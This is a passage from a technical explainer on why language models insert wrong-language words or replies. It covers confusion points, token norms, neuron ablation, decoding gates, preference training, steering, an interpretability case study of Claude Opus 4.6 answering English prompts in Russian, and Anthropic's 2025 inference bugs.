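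Goncharov and colleagues found a similar pattern in two small models. They used sentences with the same meaning in five languages, so that most of the variation between hidden states came from language. The states formed loose groups by language in the early layers and sharply separate groups in the final layers. In the final layers, a state's position along a single direction distinguished between two languages with 96% to 100% accuracy.

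They then adjusted that direction in the last two layers of Llama 3.2 1B while the model continued texts that began in English and switched to Chinese halfway through. This lowered its score on an index of language mixing from 0.64 to 0.03, close to the 0.02 for purely English input. But small changes in the strength of the adjustment could make the model repeat itself endlessly, and the team did not check whether the text kept its meaning.

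In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) traced the timing in newer models. They took texts that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied hidden states from the good run into the bad one. For comparison, they also copied in states from good translations of unrelated texts. States from unrelated texts should help just as much if they carry only the language, but if states carry content, only those from the matching text should help.

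| Model | Total layers | Switch to English begins | Content begins to transfer | Specific other language emerges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Gemma, states copied from matching and unrelated texts switched the output to English equally well at layer 16, but at layer 17 the matching states did better. The change was clearest on multiple-choice reading questions, where copying the matching state gave 22% correct answers at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. States from unrelated questions never did much better than chance.

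Qian and Scherrer interpret the first step as an English default that comes before content. However, the states that caused the switch came from prompts that asked for English, so they may have carried that request rather than a default. The evidence for the last step is also thin because it comes from closely related languages. Copying a state changed Norwegian to Swedish in at most 12% of cases, and the figure for Ukrainian and Russian was 8%.

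The order in which a model selects language and content may also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues found that the model selected Italian before it selected the concept, but they mention a parallel study of factual recall that found the opposite order. The experiments all indicate that language and content are partly separate, but they don't establish an order that holds for every model.

A feature can also mark a language without controlling which language the model writes in. In Gemma's later layers, a small set of features accounted for more than 90% of the difference between related languages, but changing them did not switch the output language. For English, copying whole hidden states switched 76% to 97% of outputs, while changing hand-picked language features left the rate at its normal 0% to 5%.

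### What sharing explains about leakage

Because of this sharing, a model can write the right meaning in the wrong language. In the invented example, 花 had the higher logit because later layers raised the Chinese entry to 5. If they had raised it only to 1, "flower" would have had a logit of 10 and 花 a logit of 9, giving "flower" a 73% chance of appearing in a Chinese sentence.

Some of the errors described earlier fit this account. When Qwen3-235B put the Chinese character for "north" into the Korean for "North Atlantic", it expressed the right meaning in the wrong language. "Epígraf瓦解" fits less well, because the Chinese part means "collapse" and has nothing to do with captions. If a tester translates a stray word and it makes no sense in the sentence, a shared concept is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

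Sharing alone can't explain when errors happen, because it is also present when the reply is correct. English equivalents appeared inside Llama 3.1 70B for 55% of the Mandarin words it wrote, yet it almost never replied in the wrong language to the 2024 benchmark's monolingual prompts. Training can also change the output far more than it changes the internal lean towards English. Bayazit and colleagues found only modest internal differences between pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions, whereas instruction tuning sharply lowered Llama 3's pass rate on the benchmark.

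Leakage requires some further failure. Because models handle language and concept partly separately, this failure could occur in at least two places. A model might select the wrong language from the start, which could produce a whole reply in English, or select the right language but fail to apply it to a single word at the output step.

Removing the sharing to prevent leakage would also stop skills, knowledge and some of the effects of safety training from carrying over between languages. Anthropic points out that Claude may be able to learn something in one language and use it in another. About 2.6 billion of Llama 2's two trillion training tokens, or 0.13%, were Chinese. Without sharing, the model would have had to learn everything it could do in Chinese from those tokens.

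## Why a wrong-language word wins at the last step: the Qwen and neuron studies

Shared representations explain how a wrong-language word with the right meaning becomes a candidate, but not why the model picks it over its equivalent in the right language. To find out, researchers have examined confusion points, the steps at which a model could sample a token from another language.

### Inside a confusion point

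Marchisio and colleagues took the first measurements on Command R's replies to 15 Chinese prompts. The model switched to English at nine of about 1,500 steps. At those nine steps, no candidate was clearly the most likely. Top-p kept 3.6 candidates on average, compared with 1.6 elsewhere, and the entropy was more than three times as high. In one reply the software drew the English word "called", which was only the third most likely candidate, with a 22% chance. Greedy decoding would have prevented that error.

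Qwen3-8B often fails differently, giving a wrong-language token a higher logit even when a right-language token is among its top candidates. When Zhang and colleagues had it translate English sentences, the wrong-language token ranked first at 56.74% of confusion points, and a right-language token was in the top three at 99.29% of them. Both percentages fit a sample of 141 points.

Greedy decoding doesn't fix language leakage, because it always picks the top-ranked token, even when that token is in the wrong language. With Qwen3-8B, it lowered the share of translations containing stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

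The Zhang and colleagues conference poster gives the probabilities for one such error. Qwen3-8B was translating a sentence about views that are "cursory, general and oversimplified" into Hebrew, and wrote the Chinese word 更加 ("even more") partway through. These were its six most likely tokens, with the norm that the next part explains:

| Token | Probability | Norm | Probability after dividing logits by norms |
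|---|---|---|---|
| 更加 (Chinese, "even more") | 26.17% | 1.64 | outside the top ten |
| המ (start of a Hebrew word) | 20.41% | 1.07 | 43.75% |
| 更为 (Chinese, "more") | 11.62% | 1.73 | outside the top ten |
| מ (start of a Hebrew word) | 9.62% | 1.05 | 26.56% |
| ה (start of a Hebrew word) | 5.49% | 1.09 | 9.77% |
| יותר (Hebrew, "more") | 4.57% | 1.22 | 2.04% |

The ten most likely tokens included seven Hebrew tokens with a combined probability of 43% and two Chinese tokens with a combined 38%. Random sampling would have produced Hebrew slightly more often than Chinese, but greedy decoding would have produced Chinese every time because the Hebrew probability was split among more tokens.

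### Why some tokens have an advantage

A token's logit is the dot product of the hidden state, h, and the token's stored list of numbers, e. If both lists are treated as arrows, the dot product depends on their lengths and on the angle between them:

logit = h · e = |h| |e| cos(h, e)

The length, or norm, of an arrow (|h| or |e|) is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At any one step, |h| is the same for every token, so a token can get a high logit because its arrow points in nearly the same direction as the hidden state or because its arrow is long.

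In an invented example, the hidden state has a norm |h| of 20. The right-language token has a norm of 1.0 and a cosine of 0.50, so its logit is 20 × 1.0 × 0.50 = 10.0. The wrong-language token fits the hidden state less well, with a cosine of 0.45, but its norm is 1.15, so its logit is 20 × 1.15 × 0.45 = 10.35. If these are the only candidates and the temperature is 1, the software draws the wrong token 59% of the time. Dividing each logit by the token's norm gives 10 for the right token and 9 for the wrong one, which lowers the wrong token's chance to 27%.

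In the Hebrew sentence, the same division removed both Chinese words from the top ten. Zhang and colleagues then checked whether tokens with large norms are more common in some languages. For each model, they took the 5% of tokens with the largest norms and calculated what percentage of each language family's tokens fell into that group. If norms were unrelated to language, every figure would be close to 5%.

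| Model | Latin-script tokens | Chinese and Japanese tokens | Tokens in other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.61% | 10.74% | 0.14% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.50% | 6.52% | 0.07% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.95% | 4.38% | 1.34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.04% | 0.94% | 2.40% |
| GPT-OSS | 7.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In Qwen3-8B, the high-norm group contains about 2,970 Chinese and Japanese tokens, but only about 27 from Hebrew, Arabic, Korean, Thai and the other scripts in the last column combined. In a Hebrew sentence, a Chinese word therefore often has an advantage that doesn't depend on the context.

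Zhang and colleagues point out that norms can't explain confusion between two languages when the tokens of both have large norms, as in English and Chinese, or small ones, as in two low-resource languages.

Some of the team's other results also fit the explanation poorly. None of GPT-OSS's Chinese or Japanese tokens are in the high-norm group, yet 0.38% of its answers to programming problems in Arabic and Hebrew contained stray Chinese or Japanese characters. Qwen3-8B has proportionally fewer high-norm tokens in Latin script than in Chinese and Japanese, but stray Latin characters appeared in 12.1% of its translations, almost three times the Chinese and Japanese rate. The top 5% is a crude cut-off, since a token can fall below it and still have a larger norm than the Hebrew token it competes with. Even so, a large norm seems to be only one of several things that can affect which token the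 model picks.

### Failed transitions in the final layers

Norms are fixed after training, so they can't explain why a model gets a word right in one sentence and wrong in the next. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) looked for the cause in the hidden state, which changes at every step.

One study examined Llama 3 8B, which often switches to English. The study used the tuned lens to list the ten most likely tokens at each layer, both just before a switch and in replies that stayed in Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Turkish. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers in both cases. In the last few layers, tokens of the right language overtook them in the replies that stayed in that language, but not in those that switched.

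The team also tested the effect of replacing a single token. At the point where Llama switched language, they replaced its token with the one chosen by a version of the same model tuned on many languages. The average line-level pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, and in Vietnamese it rose from 11% to 62%. One English token can evidently cause the model to write the rest of a reply in English. Correcting that token still left many replies with errors, however, while the multilingual version scored 96.8%.

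To find what caused the failed transitions, Nie and colleagues examined the neurons in Llama 3 8B, which has 14,336 per layer. An active neuron adds its own fixed list of numbers to the hidden state. The team rated each neuron by how much this addition raised the log probability of the wrong-language token. The most influential neurons were concentrated in the final layers.

They then switched off 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons by setting their activity to zero. The result depended on which neurons they chose. Switching off those that most often ranked as influential left the average share of lines in the right language unchanged at 35.7%. Switching off those with the highest total influence raised it to 67.1%. Switching off those whose influence fell most after multilingual tuning worked best, raising it to 77.8%.

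The improvement was uneven. With the best method, Russian rose from 28% to 89% and Italian from 40% to 95%, but Korean rose only from 24% to 40% and Japanese from 17% to 50%. For those two languages, 100 neurons account for only part of the problem.

Nie and colleagues found little damage to the model's other abilities. Accuracy at judging whether a review is positive fell only from 98.4% to 98.2%. On XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, average accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9%, with larger falls in Russian (37% to 30%) and Vietnamese (46% to 37%). But XNLI is a weak test of damage here, because the model's starting score was already close to the 33% expected from guessing among three possible answers.

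The best method has limited use as a remedy because it requires a multilingual version of the same model, and that version already gets 98% of lines right. The experiment is more useful as evidence about the cause, because switching off the neurons changed the language of the output. That evidence comes from one English-centred model answering prompts in a single language, so it may not apply to a stray Chinese word in Hebrew text.

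The two explanations are compatible. If the final layers move the hidden state only partway towards Hebrew, Hebrew and Chinese tokens may fit it about equally well, and the token with the larger norm then wins. Neither team tested this combination.

### Prompts and boosted logits

The simplest remedy is to name the language in the prompt. Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026), in *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, had Llama 3 8B summarise news articles in eight languages. When the Thai prompt didn't specify a language, 99.4% of the summaries were in the wrong language. Asking for Thai cut this to 2.3%. In Korean, the same change still left 27.3% in the wrong language.

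Adding examples to the prompt has a less predictable effect. Marchisio and colleagues gave the pretrained Command R five sample questions with answers, and its monolingual line-level pass rate rose from 86.2% to 99.0%. But a single example lowered the finished Command R's rate from 98.6% to 68.3%. The examples were in a different language from the question, which may explain the drop.

Ukarapol and colleagues went further and added a constant to the logit of every token in the target language's script, as well as to numbers, special characters and the token that ends a reply. In the invented example above, adding 1 to the right token's logit would cut the wrong token's chance from 59% to 34%. The boosted tokens' chances relative to one another stay the same, because each gets the same addition. With this boost, 10.4% of the Korean summaries and none of the Thai ones were in the wrong language,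 and the summaries matched human-written ones about as well as before.

A constant boost can also suppress foreign words that belong in the text. An adaptive version therefore applies the boost only when the most probable token in the target script and the most probable token outside it have similar probabilities. A foreign word that the model strongly favours can still appear, whether it belongs in the text or is an error. The adaptive version also slowed generation from 1,146 to 838 tokens per second, while the constant boost did not slow it. Both versions identify languages by script, so they do little to keep English words out of French.

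### The Language Confusion Gate

The gate that Zhang and colleagues built removes tokens instead of boosting them, and the user doesn't have to specify a language. It divides the vocabulary into four families: Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, and everything else, which the team calls low-resource. At each step it works as follows:

1. A small neural network takes the model's final hidden state and predicts which families the next token may come from.
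2. The software checks whether any token it could draw under the current temperature, top-k and top-p settings belongs to another family. If not, it draws as usual.
3. If so, it removes the disallowed tokens and draws from the rest.

In an example on the team's poster, a model was translating into Thai a request to treat a place with respect. Two Thai letters each had a probability of 18.4%, and two forms of the Chinese character 庄, which begins a word for "solemn", had 16.2% and 11.1%. The gate allowed only the low-resource family, so the Chinese characters could no longer appear.

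Three rules limit the damage if the gate predicts the wrong families. It never removes symbols or low-resource tokens. It always allows tokens from the same family as the most recent non-symbol token. It does nothing if none of the model's leading candidates belong to the predicted families.

Training the gate required no human labels. The team ran the model on about 78,000 samples in more than 200 languages, divided each logit by the token's norm, and recorded which families remained among the top candidates. They then trained the gate to predict those families without changing the model.

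The norm-adjusted gate reduced stray Latin characters more than a gate trained on ordinary logits, which supports the norm explanation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of translations with stray Latin characters fell from 8.4% to 5.7% with the ordinary gate and to 2.9% with the norm-adjusted one. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 12.1% to 6.2% and 2.0%, respectively. Translation quality did not fall.

The gate's main side effect is that it can block legitimate foreign words. It would have blocked 13.3% of the English tokens in cases where human annotators judged that Qwen3-8B had used English appropriately within another language. The gate had little effect on programming. Qwen3-8B solved 67.9% of problems on the first attempt without it and 67.2% with it.

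The gate adds about 0.4% to the computing time of each step, and according to the poster, Qwen's production system uses it. Someone who tests a downloaded Qwen model may therefore see more stray characters than a user of the company's own service.

The gate works with script families, so it can't stop an English word in a Spanish sentence. It also can't separate two low-resource languages. In an example from *TLPO*, Llama 3.1 8B put Ukrainian words into a Korean reply. The gate would let them through because it places Ukrainian and Korean in the same family and never removes tokens from that family.

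### Training against confusion

Developers can also change the model itself. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, suspected that models mix languages because ordinary training never penalises it. They found that during pretraining, two families of small models became steadily better at predicting both pure Korean text and mixed-language text, and the gap between the two kinds of text did not widen.

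The team therefore tried preference training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies to the same prompt. Here, the preferred reply was in Korean and the rejected one in English. They used odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which trains the model on the preferred reply and adds a penalty when the rejected one is too likely.

At a high temperature of 1.2, only 0.5% of OLMo2-7B's replies had more than 90% of their sentences almost wholly in Korean. This rose to 96.8% after ORPO, but plain supervised fine-tuning on the Korean replies reached the same figure without any penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to widen the gap between preferred and rejected replies, reached only 52.1%. These results show that training on good Korean helps, but not that the penalty was necessary.

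Lee and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy on a Korean multiple-choice test. But when Zhang and colleagues also used ORPO, accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 61.4% to 57.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.1% to 43.2% for Llama 3.1 8B.

A possible reason is that these methods train on whole replies, although only a few tokens may be wrong. *TLPO* (token-level policy optimisation) corrects the model only at the first wrong-language token. It takes the 16 most likely tokens there and lets the model continue briefly from each one to check whether a foreign character appears. It then lowers the probability of the tokens that led to a foreign character and raises the probability of the others.

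The size of each adjustment depends on the token's original probability, p, and its reward, R:

A = p (R − μ) / Z

μ is the average reward, weighted by probability, and Z scales the adjustments so that their absolute values add up to 1. Suppose the candidates are a wrong-language token with a probability of 0.4 and two right-language tokens with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. If the reward is 0 for the wrong-language token and 1 for the others, μ is 0.5 and the adjustments are −0.5, +0.375 and +0.125. The training signal for the more likely right-language token is three times as strong as for the other, which helps to preserve the model's original preference between them.

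The Samsung SDS researchers behind *TLPO* compared it with other training methods on four small models and four languages: Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. These are the averages when English words don't count as errors:

| Training method | Replies with no stray words | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 96.7% | 58.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.1% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% |
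| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed wrong-language words almost as well as TLPO, but it lowered accuracy by more than seven points. Lee and colleagues may have missed such a drop because they tested only Korean questions, while this comparison also covered mathematics, science and tasks in English.

Even TLPO noticeably reduced accuracy when the researchers treated every English word as an error. The share of clean replies rose from 63.3% to 77.6%, but accuracy fell from 58.2% to 56.2%. The researchers suggest that suppressing English interferes with knowledge the model stores mainly in English.

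### Steering hidden states

Steering leaves the model's weights alone and changes its hidden states while it writes. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, started from the same sentences in many languages. For each layer they calculated the average hidden state in each language, then subtracted the average across all the languages. Since the sentences had the same meaning, the subtraction removed most of the content and left a vector, r, for the language itself. To move a reply from the prompt's language (the source) to the requested one (the target), they changed each hidden state to

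h + α (r_target − r_source) / |r_target − r_source|

where α sets the strength of the change.

The effect was largest when a prompt in one language asked for an answer in another, with neither necessarily English. Steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's average line-level pass rate on such questions from 33.1% to 93.7%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 16.6% to 25.4%. Because an answer had to be in the requested language to count as correct, about half of the right-language replies were correct before steering and about 27% afterwards. The additional right-language replies may have been to harder questions, but many of them were wrong.

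When the question and answer were in the same language, steering lowered Llama's accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%, while an earlier steering method lowered it to 52.8%. Sterz and colleagues suggest that the earlier method did more harm because it changed only some entries of each hidden state, producing combinations that later layers don't normally receive.

Steering can be hard to adjust. Goncharov and colleagues had to search for a suitable strength for each language pair, and their method could make a model repeat itself. They tested only models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and steered only towards English.

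Other researchers steer with individual features instead of averages. *LangFIR* (2026) finds features that are active on text in one language and discards any that are also active on random tokens. Removing the features it kept made the model worse at predicting that language but not others. The method also controlled the output language of Gemma 3 4B, where Qian and Scherrer's hand-picked features had failed, which suggests that how features are selected matters. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) finds that control also depends on the choice of layers, and is more stable when researchers choose them based on how the model organises languages internally.

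Sterz and colleagues tested the layers of Qwen 2.5 by leaving them out of the steering one at a time. Leaving out either of the first two layers hurt the results most, followed by some of the last ones. Nie and colleagues had located Llama's failure in the final layers. The findings may differ because the models do, but an early correction can also compensate for an error that arises later, so the layers where steering works best need not be the ones where the error began.

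## Claude Opus 4.6 answering English prompts in Russian: a fault in the training data

Some wrong-language replies don't start with two tokens of nearly equal probability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes early versions of the model that sometimes answered prompts written entirely in English in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish.

The published example is a short message from a person in distress who is awake at 3 a.m., drinking vodka while their mother sleeps in the next room. The message is in English and doesn't mention Russia or the Russian language, but an early version of the model answered in Russian. A person in that situation may urgently need help that they can't get from a reply they can't read.

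Anthropic's researchers looked for the cause in the model's hidden states, using a tool that puts those states into words, which the system card calls an activation oracle. Three months later, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller account of the tool and the case.

### Putting a hidden state into words

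A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a single hidden state in place of a word and writes a few short passages describing it. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only this description and tries to rebuild the hidden state.

If h is the original hidden state and ĥ the rebuilt one, the error is |h − ĥ|², the squared distance between them. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average error. The reconstructor learns by comparing its output with the original, while the verbalizer learns through reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to small errors. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

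FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average hidden state. A score of 1 means perfect rebuilding, and 0 means that the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received a hidden state as input. The team therefore began by training both copies on text snippets paired with summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. In later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style of these summaries.

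### Signs of Russian before the reply

The researchers ran the tool on every token of the distressed message. At the word "next", early in the first sentence, the verbalizer's output included "the text opens with Russian". At "sitting", its output described a message in broken English, probably translated from Russian. The word "vodka" can't have prompted either description because it comes later in the message. This kind of model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at one word can't contain information about later words.

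Anthropic got a similar result with a separate method, which breaks the model's hidden states down into features. One feature that raises the logits of words such as "Russia" and "Moscow" also became active at "next".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. The word was therefore not necessary for the switch to Russian, but it may have made the switch more likely. If replacing it had cut the share of Russian replies from 90% to 40%, for example, the model would still have answered in Russian some of the time. Measuring the word's effect would require many replies to each version of the prompt.

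The team also examined five transcripts, one for each language, and searched the verbalizer's descriptions for language names. In each transcript, the language of the eventual reply appeared repeatedly, well before the model wrote anything in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed close to zero, so the verbalizer was not naming languages at random.

However, all five transcripts contained a switch. A fuller test would also include English prompts that the model answered in English. If the descriptions of those prompts mentioned Russian just as often, the early signs of Russian would not explain why the model switched.

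### The mismatched training pairs

Signs of a foreign language often appeared before any plausible cue in the prompt, so the researchers suspected the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. They guessed that some examples were originally in another language, and that the prompt had been translated into English but the response had mistakenly been left untranslated. They later found training data that matched this description.

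Most English prompts in the training data have English responses, so such pairs would not teach a model to answer every English prompt in Russian. To fit both kinds of example, the model would have to learn how the faulty pairs differ, such as by phrasing carried over from Russian.

A rare fault in the training data can have a large effect on certain prompts. Suppose a training set has 100,000 English prompts, and 100 of them were translated from Russian, but their responses were not. A certain phrase occurs in 60 of these 100 prompts and in 100 of the other 99,900. Of the 160 prompts with the phrase, 60 have Russian responses, so a model that learned these frequencies would answer in Russian 37.5% of the time when the phrase appeared. Without the phrase, the rate would be 40 in 99,840, or 0.04%.

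This account fits the description at "sitting", because recognising translations from Russian would help a model predict the responses in the faulty pairs. If the distressed message was itself a translation, the model may have identified its origin correctly and only chosen the wrong language for the reply.

### How reliable the descriptions are

Natural language autoencoders often produce false details. The description at "next", for example, was false if taken literally, because the message opens in English. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that, among the Opus 4.6 tool's claims that can be checked against the text, 64% of those about the general theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about other details.

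Tools for smaller models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the tools' claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. In one example, from a similar tool for a Qwen model, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The tool's description was right that the text was about someone's real name, but it gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

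The descriptions still contain useful information. When Lek and colleagues gave another model only the descriptions from the four released tools, it correctly answered 79% to 86% of multiple-choice questions about properties of the source texts, such as topic, sentiment and language.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers trained one tool for a small Qwen model in the normal way and began training another on deliberately false summaries. Their reconstruction scores were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68, but only 7.6% of the first tool's claims were plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's.

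The same researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting summary. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 rounds, probably because a sentence that never changes can't help distinguish one hidden state from another. Training may therefore remove repeated phrases that carry no information but leave false details that help the reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens, which they found were more often true. The foreign-language claim is a theme that recurs across several tokens, and the separate feature also supports it for Russian. The claim about broken English is less secure because it is a specific detail from a single token.

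### Whether the pairs caused the switching

It is harder to show that the faulty pairs caused the behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says they did, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write only that the data corroborated their hypothesis. A large training set can contain many kinds of faulty example, and researchers who look for one kind may find it even if it does not affect the model.

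A direct test would be to train two copies of the same early version, one with the pairs and one without, and compare how often each switches language on the same prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report running this test or fixing the fault, and the system card's section on language switching gives no cause.

If later versions stopped switching languages, that alone would not show that a fix had worked. Anthropic's system card describes another early fault, in which the model referred to instructions from a fictional company that were not in the prompt. This fault became much rarer in the final version even though Anthropic had taken no steps against it.

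Finding a fault that the researchers had predicted is stronger evidence than noticing one by chance, but they may not have needed the tool to predict it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the switching to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. Opus 4.1 named the mismatched pairs first in 9 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.5 named them first in 3 of 10 and among its first three guesses in 6. Both models' training data ended before the paper on the tool appeared, so they could not have learned the answer from it. However, the people who wrote the description knew the cause and may have unintentionally hinted at it.

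The mismatched pairs remain the most likely cause. They would lead the model to answer an English prompt entirely in one particular foreign language, as it did here, and no published evidence points to another cause.

### A belief about the user

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the descriptions as evidence that the model suspected the user was not a native English speaker. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies a hidden state, not that it correctly explains what the state does. They question the word "belief" in another of the team's experiments, where a state that influenced the model's choice might have been a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer.

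Their objection applies here too. The hidden state could have represented a Russian user, a text translated from Russian or a plan to reply in Russian, and the verbalizer might have mentioned Russian in all three cases. The Russia feature doesn't show which of these it was either, since any of them could activate it.

Changing the hidden state could at least show whether it affects the reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet that Opus 4.6 normally ended with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt hidden states from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own state. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time. A similar edit from "Russian" to "French" might change the language of the reply, but the team does not report trying it. Even if it worked, it would not show whether the hidden state represented a belief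 about the user or a plan for the reply.

On any of these readings, the fault differs from a stray token. Filtering out the Chinese candidates would have corrected Qwen3-8B's Hebrew sentence, but Opus 4.6 wrote whole replies in Russian. Russian tokens were probably the leading candidates from the start, so a lower temperature would be unlikely to help. The Language Confusion Gate would not block such a reply because it never removes Cyrillic tokens.

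The better remedy is to correct the training data. Developers could run a language detector on the prompt and response of each training example and review the mismatches. They could not delete every mismatch, because some would be legitimate, such as translation requests.

### What testers can miss

If the language of a reply depends on what the model infers about the writer, a fixed set of English prompts may never reveal the fault. In the invented example, a tester with 500 English prompts that lacked the telltale phrase would have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one Russian reply, while 20 prompts with the phrase would produce seven or eight Russian replies on average.

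A broader test would include English prompts written by native speakers of many languages, as well as English translations of prompts from other languages. Test designers often correct unusual phrasing, but they should keep some of it because it may trigger the fault. At least some prompts should also omit instructions such as "Reply in English", which could hide the fault.

A model's guess about who is writing might affect the content of its reply as well as the language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool can reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the context suggests them. A language detector would miss a model that gave different safety advice, in English, to people it took to be Russian. To find such a difference, testers would have to compare the content of replies to similar prompts from different kinds of writer. The Opus 4.6 case provides no evidence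 that this happens.

Natural language autoencoders are of limited help for routine testing. The verbalizer writes up to about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so examining every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. In tests on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B, Karvonen and colleagues found that access to such a tool did not help an AI agent predict whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

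Testers can instead change the prompt and measure the result, which requires no access to hidden states or training data. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, Gemma misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 replies. Renaming two of its parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. An automated investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments cost about $1 to $2 in fees for the model that ran it. Testers could use the same method on a wrong-language reply, changing one possible cue at a time and counting how often the model still replies in the wrong language.

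## Foreign words in ChatGPT and Claude replies: software faults, polluted vocabulary and an unexplained case

Changing the prompt won't reveal the cause of a foreign word if the fault lies in the software that runs the model. A company runs the same trained model on many machines, each of which must calculate the logits and draw the tokens correctly. In August and September 2025, some of Anthropic's machines made errors in these steps.

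### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. On 25 August 2025 it deployed a faulty setting to the TPU servers behind its own API, the service through which other programs use Claude. An optimisation meant to speed up the servers inflated the probabilities of Thai and Chinese characters, which then appeared in English replies. According to Anthropic, someone who asked a question in English might have seen สวัสดี, a Thai greeting, in the middle of the reply. The same fault put obvious syntax errors into code.

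The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September, when Anthropic withdrew the change. Customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms did not have the problem, and it ended without retraining, so the models' weights were not the cause.

This differs from a confusion point, where the foreign token is a real candidate. Suppose the right English token has a logit of 20 and a Thai token has a logit of 0. With no other candidates and a temperature of 1, the chance of drawing the Thai token is about two in a billion. If a calculation error raises the Thai token's logit to 22, the chance rises to 88%.

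Anthropic found a separate bug affecting top-k, the step that shortlists the most probable tokens. To save time, its TPU software used an approximate version of top-k, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the results completely wrong and dropped the most probable token from the shortlist.

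An earlier workaround had hidden this bug. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was 0, and added the workaround. The company later traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. In late August 2025 engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug.

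Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports consistent with the bug. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. Anthropic then switched to exact top-k.

Anthropic does not link the compiler bug to foreign words, but the bug could produce them by dropping the most likely token. In the earlier "quick brown" example, dropping the English "fox" before the software applied top-p would raise the chance of the Chinese word from 16% to 28%.

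A third fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Because the three faults overlapped, users reported different symptoms on different platforms, and no single cause explained all the reports.

Anthropic's tests also missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A reply containing one Thai word can still reach the right answer and pass a benchmark. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. On 9 September, Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025) listed only two bugs. Their dates and models match the routing error and the compiler bug, so the list still omitted the fault behind the Thai and Chinese characters, which Anthropic had fixed a week earlier.

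The company has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It has also developed tests that more reliably distinguish working versions of the software from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service.

### Two faults at OpenAI

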